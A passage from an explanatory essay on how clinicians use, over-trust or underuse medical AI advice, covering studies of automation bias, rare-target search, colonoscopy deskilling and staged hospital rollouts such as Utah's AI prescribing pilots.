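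The doctors' ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. At the average rates, a doctor would have treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, and both groups would usually have recovered at similar rates. If the drug had raised recovery by 68 percentage points, to 70%, almost no untreated patients would have recovered. A useless drug should have scored near the bottom of the rating scale, even though some doctors may have used the scale more loosely than the researchers did, since 50 meant only "moderately effective".

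After seeing all 60 outcomes, the doctors in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, a little above neutral. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI significantly affected how often they gave the drug, so a doctor's stated opinion of the system was a poor guide to how much its labels had influenced her.

Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the labels could have been sensible. The disease was unfamiliar, the doctors had no other information about the patients, and nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, in a version that did not attribute the labels to an AI. That earlier result fits the reply by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, because it suggests that people will trust a plausible classification from almost any source.

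### How much bad advice gets through

The highest rate of harmful decisions comes from a 2026 preprint, not yet peer reviewed, on neurocritical care (the treatment of life-threatening brain conditions). According to Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, 225 physicians worked through written cases with AI advice. They made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the advice was designed to steer them towards one, compared with 2.0% when it was not. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

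That is alarming, but physicians also avoided harm in about half of the targeted decisions without suspecting that anyone had tampered with the advice. They could apparently disagree with a recommendation without concluding that something was wrong with the system. A physician who rejects a bad suggestion without reporting it may protect her own patient but leave the fault in place for the next. The comparison again has no group without AI, so the 2.0% may partly reflect help from good advice.

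Errors in drafted text may be even easier to miss. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and missed, on average, two thirds of the erroneous drafts. Checking and sending a prewritten reply may encourage less thought than reaching a diagnosis.

Physicians did much better in a sepsis experiment reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used a real model that recommends how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In a test on the records of 6,928 patients, the model's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original clinicians' decisions, but this advantage shrank significantly,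 and may even have reversed, for some kinds of complex patient. The researchers therefore wrote six complex cases, had five sepsis experts rate every possible treatment, and gave the cases to 228 critical care physicians in the United States.

The physicians chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions without AI and 56.3% when they saw a single recommended treatment, a difference that was not statistically significant. They still did better than if they had always followed the recommendation, which would have given an optimal treatment in 31.8% of decisions. When the AI instead listed options to consider or options to avoid, the physicians chose an optimal treatment in 47.9% and 42.9% of decisions, respectively.

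It is less clear whether the physicians could tell when the recommendation was poor. They chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions when they saw it and in 8.0% when they did not, and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. How often they chose a neighbouring plan, such as one with the same drugs and slightly more fluid, varied with the quality of the advice. That share fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the advice was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor, though the rise could be due to chance. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation", and suggest that a questionable recommendation prompts physicians to reconsider the case.

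Another possibility is that many of the model's errors were near misses. When the advice was poor, plans close to the recommended one were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away, so a physician who moved only partway towards the recommendation had a good chance of choosing the right one. Partial adjustment would help much less if the model confidently suggested the wrong disease. This may help explain why these physicians did so well while those in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, where the errors were deliberate and clinically significant, became so much less accurate in their diagnoses. Counting advice only as followed or rejected would also miss cases where a physician accepts the recommended drug but changes the dose.

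### Right advice that makes little difference

Clinicians can also lose a great deal by underusing good advice. In the pooled second-opinion studies described earlier, they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the AI. The evidence from large language models is less direct. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on up to six cases using their usual resources, with or without a language model. The physicians' median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

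The scores alone don't show whether the physicians rejected good advice or never received it, since they had to ask the model for it. Some may have asked a narrow question and never seen the diagnosis that the model could have given them. Training in how to question the model could help these physicians. Others may have seen the diagnosis and dismissed it, and they would need a better reason to believe the model.

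*First, do NOHARM* (2025) includes a randomised study of physicians handling clinical consultations. It scores each set of recommendations using F1, a measure that rewards appropriate actions and penalises inappropriate ones. The researchers calculated the score physicians would have achieved by adding every recommendation from the AI assistant, GPT-5.4, to their own. This score was significantly higher than the one they actually achieved with the assistant. On average, using more of the assistant's advice would have helped, even after counting its unsuitable suggestions. The calculation can't show which suggestions a physician should have refused.

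### Flags from software and flags from colleagues

Breast screening offers evidence from real patients. In a trial led by Karin Dembrower, a radiologist at Sweden's Karolinska Institute, radiologists and a program called Lunit INSIGHT MMG read the mammograms of 54,991 women. Any reader, human or software, could send an examination to a group of radiologists, who discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The trial appears to be ScreenTrustCAD. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the first two readers in ScreenTrustCAD could not see the software's results, so it could not have influenced their initial readings.

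The percentages below come from Murphy, in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. The last column multiplies them together.

| Who flagged the examination | Women recalled after discussion | Positive predictive value | Cancers per 1,000 flags (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | About 5 |
| The software | 4.6% | 22% | About 10 |
| One radiologist and the software | 38.6% | 25% | About 97 |
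| Two radiologists | 57.2% | Not given | – |

The group was three times as likely to recall a woman when a radiologist had flagged her mammogram as when the software had. Murphy describes the positive predictive value as the share of flagged examinations in which tests confirmed cancer. This definition can hardly be right for the software, because doctors recalled only 4.6% of the women it flagged and so could not have confirmed cancer in 22% of them. The figures make sense as shares of the women recalled, and the last column is based on that assumption.

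On that reading, a recall prompted by the software was more than six times as likely to find cancer as one prompted by a radiologist. Some of that gap would appear even if the group had judged every image perfectly, so it overstates how much the group undervalued the software. The group recalled only about one in 22 of the women flagged by the software, presumably the most suspicious cases, and a stricter selection will usually contain a higher share of cancers. The last column is a fairer comparison because it starts from all the flags, and there the software's advantage falls to about two to one.

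Even so, radiologists acted on human flags three times as often as on software flags, although the human flags led to the detection of half as many cancers. They probably could have found more cancer with the same number of recalls by recalling more of the women the software flagged and fewer of those their colleagues flagged. To confirm this, researchers would need to know how many of the women whom the software flagged but radiologists did not recall later developed cancer. If very few did, the radiologists were right to dismiss those flags.

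### What useful AI can add

The MASAI trial, also in Sweden, gives a better idea of what can be lost when radiologists ignore useful software. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software sorted examinations into those needing one reader and those needing two, and helped readers find suspicious areas. Radiologists still read every examination, so the software could lead to an extra diagnosis only if they acted on its help.

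The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Screening with AI was therefore not meaningfully worse by the trial's own criterion, but the trial did not show that it reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (80.5% versus 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AI also cut the reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

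In ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the gain in sensitivity came with 76 more cancers found by screening (338 with AI, 262 without) but only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance may explain part of that difference. The rest of the extra cancers were presumably ones that ordinary screening would have found in a later round, or that would never have caused symptoms.

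Detecting more cancers can help women by finding disease a screening round earlier, but it can also expose them to unnecessary treatment for cancers that would never have harmed them. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel takes the more hopeful view, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up will provide better evidence than tumour type. MASAI supports the claim that radiologists can find more cancers with AI without losing specificity, and therefore that they would find fewer if they routinely dismissed the software. It can't show how often its radiologists wrongly dismissed a mark, because it compared two whole ways of organising screening.

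### Which clinicians follow it?

Experience seems to protect some clinicians from bad advice. In research described in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students doing the same task deferred to it more. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy among 111 medical students, while correct ones gave no significant benefit.

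Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians, and found more mixed results. Ten of the studies compared clinicians' responses to AI by expertise. Five of these found that experts followed the AI less often than others did, and five found no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Nine studies found that AI helped the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more.

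These results are compatible. A specialist who rarely takes the software's advice will avoid many of its errors but miss some of its help. Whether she benefits overall depends on how good she is compared with the software, and on whether it tends to be right in the cases she finds difficult. Jackson and colleagues see signs that trust is reasonably well calibrated across groups, since the clinicians with the least to gain from AI tend to trust it least. But individual clinicians often could not tell a correct recommendation from an incorrect one.

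In 10 of the 11 studies that examined the link, clinicians' attitudes to AI before they used it predicted whether they would accept its advice. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues seem to contradict this, but they measured attitudes after the task and used only one kind of advice, which the doctors had not been told to doubt. None of the 11 studies tested whether a favourable attitude led to better or worse decisions. A hospital that persuades sceptical staff to like its AI can therefore expect them to follow it more, but has no assurance that patients will benefit.

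The correctness of the advice had the most predictable effect. Wrong advice reduced clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies, though they showed some resistance to it. In two studies they agreed with incorrect recommendations less often than with correct ones, and in others wrong advice lowered their confidence or their trust in the system.

Only two of the 45 studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI when it was wrong; most measured overall accuracy instead. Twelve used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled, and two took place in real clinical practice. Only one followed clinicians' use of a system over time, for two weeks, and none gave clinicians feedback on their own performance or the AI's.

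## Why do people miss AI errors once errors become rare?

Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half the cases that one group of doctors saw, so a doctor who noticed one error had good reason to look for more. Software that hospitals want to keep is wrong much less often, and its users may go weeks without seeing it fail. When it does fail, they may miss the error because they have stopped checking or give up too soon. They may also want stronger evidence before they contradict a system that is nearly always right. Some may have lost part of the skill they need to recognise the error, because the software has been doing that work.

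For decades, psychologists have studied reduced checking and the search for rare targets, mostly with volunteers who were not clinicians. The evidence on loss of skill comes from doctors, but it is newer and is limited to a handful of colonoscopy studies.

### Checking less

In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, non-pilots in a flight simulator did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They had to step in when the system failed. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, report that participants caught more than 70% of faults when they monitored the engines themselves. The rate fell substantially when the automation did the monitoring, unless watching the automation was their only task.

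*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that people with several tasks were most complacent when the automation's reliability was high and constant. In another experiment, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but they still did worse than people working by hand.

In a later review, Parasuraman and Manzey explained complacency as a shift of attention, in which a person with several tasks attends less to the automated one and more to those that only she can do. Eye-tracking studies support this explanation. People who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process, and moving that display to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem. Gouraud and colleagues describe an Eastern Airlines jet that crashed in clear weather while its crew concentrated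 on a red light in the cockpit. The crew did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending.

Parasuraman and Manzey point out that shifting attention in this way may be rational, particularly when the automation is very reliable. This makes complacency hard to diagnose. A nurse who checks a system as often as its risks justify will still miss some errors, so a missed error doesn't prove that she was complacent. To show that she was, an investigator would have to work out how often she should have checked and compare it with how often she did.

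People do not always put the attention that automation frees to good use. In a simulator study by Casner and Schooler, pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they were not interacting with the system. They tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight.

Complacency is probably a bigger danger in some clinical jobs than in others. A nurse with eight patients and a sepsis score on a screen is much like the people who had to manage the fuel, and her attention will tend to go to the patients. A radiologist reading one mammogram at a time, with the software's marks in front of her, is closer to the people who only had to watch the automation, although phone calls and a long worklist also compete for her attention. This is an informed guess, because nobody in these experiments was doing clinical work.

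### Searching for something rare

People also miss rare things when they are looking for them. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and up to 30% when only 1% did. This rise in the share of targets missed when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

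*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) reviews the possible causes. Some misses happen because people get used to pressing "absent" and press it by mistake. But people still miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can correct their answers or are made to slow down. Eye-tracking shows that people mostly miss a rare target because they stop searching before their eyes reach it. They also become less willing to call an ambiguous object a target.

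The best evidence from clinicians comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists at a large academic hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in about three hours in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

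The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would hide a prevalence effect rather than create one. That is plausible, but people may also try harder when they know someone is scoring them. In the clinic, only one radiologist read each of the 50 inserted cases, so the true figure behind the 30% could reasonably be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. In both settings, the images carried marks from an older kind of detection software, so the experts missed these cancers despite some computer help, although the study did not test what the marks contributed.

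Other clinical studies have found little or no effect. Gur and colleagues varied how common several abnormalities were, which barely changed the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a measure of how well readers separate diseased from healthy cases across all thresholds. But readers can become more reluctant to report disease without any change in that measure, and a later reanalysis of the same data found a shift in their confidence that fits this explanation. A study of more than a million women found that radiologists' cancer detection did not decline with time on task. This is reassuring about tiredness, but we can't tell from it whether radiologists would find a larger share of cancers if cancer were more common.

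Some targets are far rarer than cancer as a whole. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. Detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, falling by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency, and players did extremely badly on the rarest items. Security staff or radiologists would presumably do better than people playing a phone game. The study is relevant to AI because some kinds of error are much rarer than others. A radiologist may see a false mark every day, and so be used to the software being wrong, but almost never encounter the one kind of tumour it regularly overlooks.

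### Rare cancers and software that misses them

Software can make the targets rarer still. In the earlier screening example, where seven in 1,000 women had cancer, the software would leave about 895 women unflagged, and one or two of them would have cancer. A radiologist reading only the unflagged mammograms would encounter cancer in about one in 640, compared with about one in 143 if she read them all. More sensitive software would miss fewer cancers, so cancer would be even rarer among the mammograms it left unflagged.

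Kunar and colleagues tested how software affects the search for rare cancers. Laboratory volunteers, mostly in their twenties, learned to recognise tumours that the researchers had pasted onto real mammograms. In one experiment, 24 people looked for a single type of cancer with the help of a red box. The box surrounded 60% of the cancers, appeared in the wrong place for 20% and did not appear for the other 20%. In another experiment, people looked for a range of cancerous and benign masses. The table gives the share of cancers that participants missed.

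| What the software did | One type of cancer, common (50%) | One type of cancer, rare (2%) | Range of masses, common | Range of masses, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Boxed the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% | 24.8% | 24.4% |
| Showed no box | 1.7% | 25.8% | 13.5% | 16.3% |
| No software (separate experiments) | 0.7% | 10.2% | 8.5% | 20.0% |

When the single type of cancer was rare and the software showed no box, volunteers missed 25.8% of the cancers, compared with 10.2% for volunteers who never had the software. Averaged over all the cancers, people with the software missed about 11.5%, so the gains from correct boxes roughly cancelled the losses from missing and misplaced ones. The two groups consisted of different people and did different numbers of trials, so this comparison is approximate.

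With a range of masses, rarity made no reliable difference once people had the software. This offers little reassurance about screening, because the volunteers raised many false alarms. When masses were rare, they reported a mass in 32% of the normal images without a box and 47% of those with one, compared with 13% in the experiment without software. People who call a third of normal images suspicious will not miss many cancers through reluctance to report them, but no screening programme could work with so many false alarms.

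A later series of four experiments replaced the box with a written message. The 152 participants came from a University of Warwick research panel and took part for course credit. Cancer was present in 10% of the images, and the software was right about two thirds of the time. People still missed more cancers when the software failed to flag them. The gap was wider when every image carried a message, including "cancer absent", than when messages appeared only on suspicious images. This suggests that a "cancer absent" message discourages searching more than no message does. The experiments had no group without software, so they can't show whether the messages did more good than harm.

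In all these experiments, the software failed on at least a third of the cancers, so the results show how people search for rare cancers with unreliable help. Participants did not have to catch the occasional mistake of a very good system, and no experiment described here has directly tested how well clinicians do that over months of work.

### How much suspicion is reasonable?

Some of this behaviour is rational. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates how well someone can tell two things apart (d′, or "d prime") from how much evidence they want before acting (their threshold). The threshold ought to depend on how common errors are.

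Suppose a doctor notices something odd about an AI output, and such oddities are ten times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the oddity raises the odds of an error from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 71%. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of 9%. The same oddity should lead her to challenge the first system's output but probably accept the second's.

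In general, she should challenge an output when

Challenging an AI output is justified when the evidence is sufficiently more likely if the AI is wrong than if it is right. The ratio of those two probabilities must exceed the ratio of right to wrong outputs, multiplied by the harm of a needless challenge relative to that of a missed error. If those harms stay the same, a challenge therefore requires stronger evidence as errors become rarer.

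If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 80 ÷ 20 = 4 for the first system and 99 ÷ 1 = 99 for the second. To see how the threshold affects detection, assume that her suspicion follows one bell curve for right outputs and another of the same width for wrong ones, with the centres two standard deviations apart (a d′ of 2). Her ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones is then the same in every row below, and only the threshold changes.

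| AI's error rate | Cost of a missed error relative to a needless challenge | Threshold | Errors caught | Right outputs challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Equal | 4 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 1% | Equal | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 25 times as great | About 4 | 62% | 4.6% |

If a missed error and a needless challenge do equal harm, an ideal checker who moves from the worse system to the better one goes from catching 62% of errors to catching 10%, without becoming any lazier or less skilled. But the harms are rarely equal in medicine. If a missed error does 25 times as much harm, she should be about as suspicious of the better system as she would be of the worse one if the harms were equal. In 1,000 outputs from the better system, she would then catch about six of the ten errors and make about 45 needless challenges. Many clinicians would find that tiresome, and a department short of time may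 in practice treat the harms as closer to equal than its patients would.

Evans and colleagues similarly think that caution about reporting rare things usually serves people well but may serve them badly in medical screening. Judging by their figures, a higher threshold may have been only part of the problem. On the usual assumptions, if only the threshold had changed, a rise in misses from 12% to 30% should have cut false positives from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. The radiologists may also have become worse at telling cancer from normal tissue in the clinic (a lower d′), as they would if they stopped searching before they had looked everywhere. But with only 50 normal cases, the gap between 20% and 10% is just five false positives, which could be due to chance. Laboratory studies of rare targets have generally found that the threshold changes and d′ does not.

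If the threshold is the problem, hospitals can try to move it, for instance by reminding staff what a missed error costs, but they will get more needless challenges in return. If people are not looking at the relevant part of the image or record, a reminder about costs may not be enough. (Warnings and test cases with known errors are possible remedies for a later section.)

### Losing the skill to check

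A clinician who has stopped checking the AI's output can start again if she can still do the task herself. The best-known evidence that AI might weaken that ability comes from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking possible growths on the screen.

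*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. These endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

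The study compared two periods retrospectively, and other things changed between them besides the introduction of the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from the waiting list, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers had no record of how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. They found no fall in the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination, but these were too rare for a firm conclusion.

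The results from the days with AI are another reason for caution. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, lower than their rate before they had any software. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that this kind of AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. So either the endoscopists had become much worse within three months, even with the software running, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour an effect on the endoscopists, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups were used to having it. A change in the patients seems at least as likely to explain part of the result.

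Even if the endoscopists did get worse, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because people with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in a few months. The researchers suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That is closer to complacency than to lost skill, and a doctor might recover from it much faster.

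*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of how endoscopists perform after AI is withdrawn. The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp (a growth, not necessarily an adenoma) of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before.

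The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors no longer expect help. Their trial also doesn't rule out a modest loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall of about five percentage points. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had gained well over a year of practice, which could have hidden some harm from the AI.

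Other evidence is more reassuring. Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline over the three years after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, although practice over that time could have masked a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of only six endoscopists, reports that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

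### What airlines do about it

Airlines have worried about lost skills for much longer. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), by Ong, Merle and colleagues, a group of clinicians and flight-safety staff, describes the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco. The pilots relied on the auto-throttle to control their speed and did not realise they had set it wrongly. The plane became too slow to stay in the air.

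Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good and the workload is low. European rules also require 48 hours in a simulator every three years. During a flight, pilots record their altitude, fuel and time to destination at regular intervals and compare them with the plan. Bainbridge thought logs were a weak remedy for inattention, but comparing readings with planned figures is harder to do absent-mindedly, because any discrepancy should be noticeable.

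Ong and colleagues want hospitals to consider a minimum amount of practice without AI, simulations in which the AI fails, and unannounced periods without it. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, propose regular "AI-off" assessments for trainee surgeons and would have them make their own diagnosis before seeing the software's. Both papers base these proposals on analogy, and neither tests them on clinicians.

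The analogy with aviation is imperfect. Pilots may not use an automatic landing system outside its certified limits on wind and other conditions, but a language model has no such limits, so a doctor can't simply learn when to switch it off. Practising without AI can also put patients at risk, which practising in a simulator does not. If the software helps to find adenomas, some patients examined without it will leave with an adenoma that it would have caught. Radiologists can avoid this by practising on old images whose answers are known. Endoscopists can't do so as easily, because they have to move the camera as well as recognise what it shows.

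### Fewer errors caught, but fewer to catch

People may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves, but patients may still be better off. Suppose one AI is right in 80% of cases and its users catch 70% of its errors, while a second is right in 99% and its users catch 20%. Errors then go uncaught in 6% of cases with the first AI and 0.8% with the second. These figures are invented, but the drop in the share of errors caught is similar to that of the ideal checker with equal costs.

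| Per 1,000 cases | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 200 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 140 | 2 |
| Errors that get through | 60 | 8 |

The users of the second system look careless, but they let far fewer errors through. Users of the first would have to catch 96% of its errors to do as well. A hospital that chose between the systems by how alert their users were would pick the wrong one, unless the eight missed errors were worse than the 60. The table does not show how serious the errors were.

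The eight might be more serious than the 60. If each did more than seven and a half times as much harm, the second system would do more harm overall. This could easily happen if the first system mostly suggested unnecessary blood tests and the second occasionally missed a cancer.

The second system's errors might also be clustered. Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 patients a month, and all 120 of the second system's errors for the year come in the month after a software update. If staff catch 20% of them, 96 get through, compared with 60 in a normal month with the first system. Staff who have seen no errors for most of a year may catch even fewer. Over the year, the second system still lets through 96 errors and the first lets through 720, so clustering makes the second system worse than the first only if harm grows faster than the number of errors. That could happen if the hospital discovered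 the fault late and had too few staff to recall and treat everyone in time. But a sudden run of errors may be easier to notice than the same number spread over a year.

The errors might instead be concentrated in one group of patients. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients have a condition that was missing from the second system's training data, and all ten errors occur among them. The AI is then wrong for 20% of this group, as often as the first system was for everybody. But its users catch only 20% of the errors instead of 70%, so eight of the 50 patients are harmed, compared with three under the first system, even though everyone else is better off. A short pilot might include too few of these patients to reveal the problem, and with an overall accuracy of 99%, nobody would have a reason to look for it.

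## What can a cautious first deployment show about rare failures?

Hospitals usually introduce an AI system in steps. Developers first test it retrospectively, on old records whose outcomes they already know. The system then runs on live patients in a silent trial, where clinicians do not see its output. In a supervised pilot, clinicians see the output and check it before anyone acts on it. If the pilot goes well, the hospital extends the system to more patients and checks it less. This is better than switching it on everywhere at once, but every step can go well even if the system has a serious fault that rarely appears.

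### What each step can find

A retrospective test can easily cover thousands of cases, but old records may differ from the data the system will receive in use. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model developed in Toronto to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. The area under its curve (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance) was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, but 0.50 in a silent trial with 150 new patients, where the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

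The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that their blockages were split differently between the left and right sides. Adjusting for both raised the score only to 0.51. The main problem was the image format, because the original scans were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new scans as JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85. In a second silent trial with 202 patients, a retrained model scored about 0.91, although it still flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys. The faulty version harmed nobody because clinicians never saw its predictions.

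A silent trial also can't show how clinicians respond to the AI's output, because they don't see it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation that hid the software's results from radiologists, and reasonably counts the absence of automation bias as a safety benefit. But the same design prevents researchers from measuring how often radiologists would follow bad advice.

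Many silent trials also test the model itself rather narrowly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials, most of which reported technical measures such as the area under the curve. Far fewer checked the outputs against a clinical ground truth established in the setting where the model ran.

A supervised pilot is the first chance to see how clinicians use the output and where they disagree with it. Pilots tend to be small because someone has to check every case. Wider release brings in enough patients, and enough kinds of patients, to reveal rare failures, but by then those failures can hurt people.

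Many AI products reach hospitals with little prospective testing on record. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports a study of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers could link only 2.5% of them to registered prospective trials.

### How a careful start can mislead

Utah's testing of AI prescribing is a well-documented example of staged release. The state does not enforce some of its licensing rules against companies running these tests. In the first pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software can approve renewals in that class on its own. The pilot excludes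 pain medication, ADHD drugs and injections. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* adds that sampling and audits continue afterwards.

A second company, Nolla Health, began offering AI prescriptions for acne creams and gels in October 2026. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), physicians check prescriptions before they go out for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400. After that, a physician checks at least 10% each month.

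These restrictions are sensible, but they make the pilot less like later use, so its results can mislead. Pilots take easier cases, the staff who volunteer are probably keener than later users, and extra checks stop errors before they reach patients. Trust can grow because few failures appear. The organisation may then relax its checks and extend the system to harder cases, about which the pilot provided little evidence.

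Software can perform very differently on harder cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that clinical AI is reliable only on common presentations that were well represented in its training data. It cites classifiers that were trained on patients of mixed ages and had much lower specificity on X-rays of children's wrists. A pilot in an adult clinic would not have revealed this problem.

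The extra checks can distort the record just as badly. Suppose an AI makes harmful recommendations in one case in 100, and reviewers stop nine out of ten of them. Harm then reaches one patient in 1,000. If the hospital removes the reviewers, harm becomes ten times as common even though the software hasn't changed.

After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A clinician still had to authorise every prescription, so this safety record covers the software and the clinicians together.

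Disagreements between the clinicians and the AI are better evidence about what might happen without the clinicians. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that, over five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Many of those renewals may have been harmless, and Doctronic's early analyses rated none of its disagreements with clinicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". Still, 9% is a lot of prescriptions for the software to renew when a physician would have wanted more information first.

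### What a clean record proves

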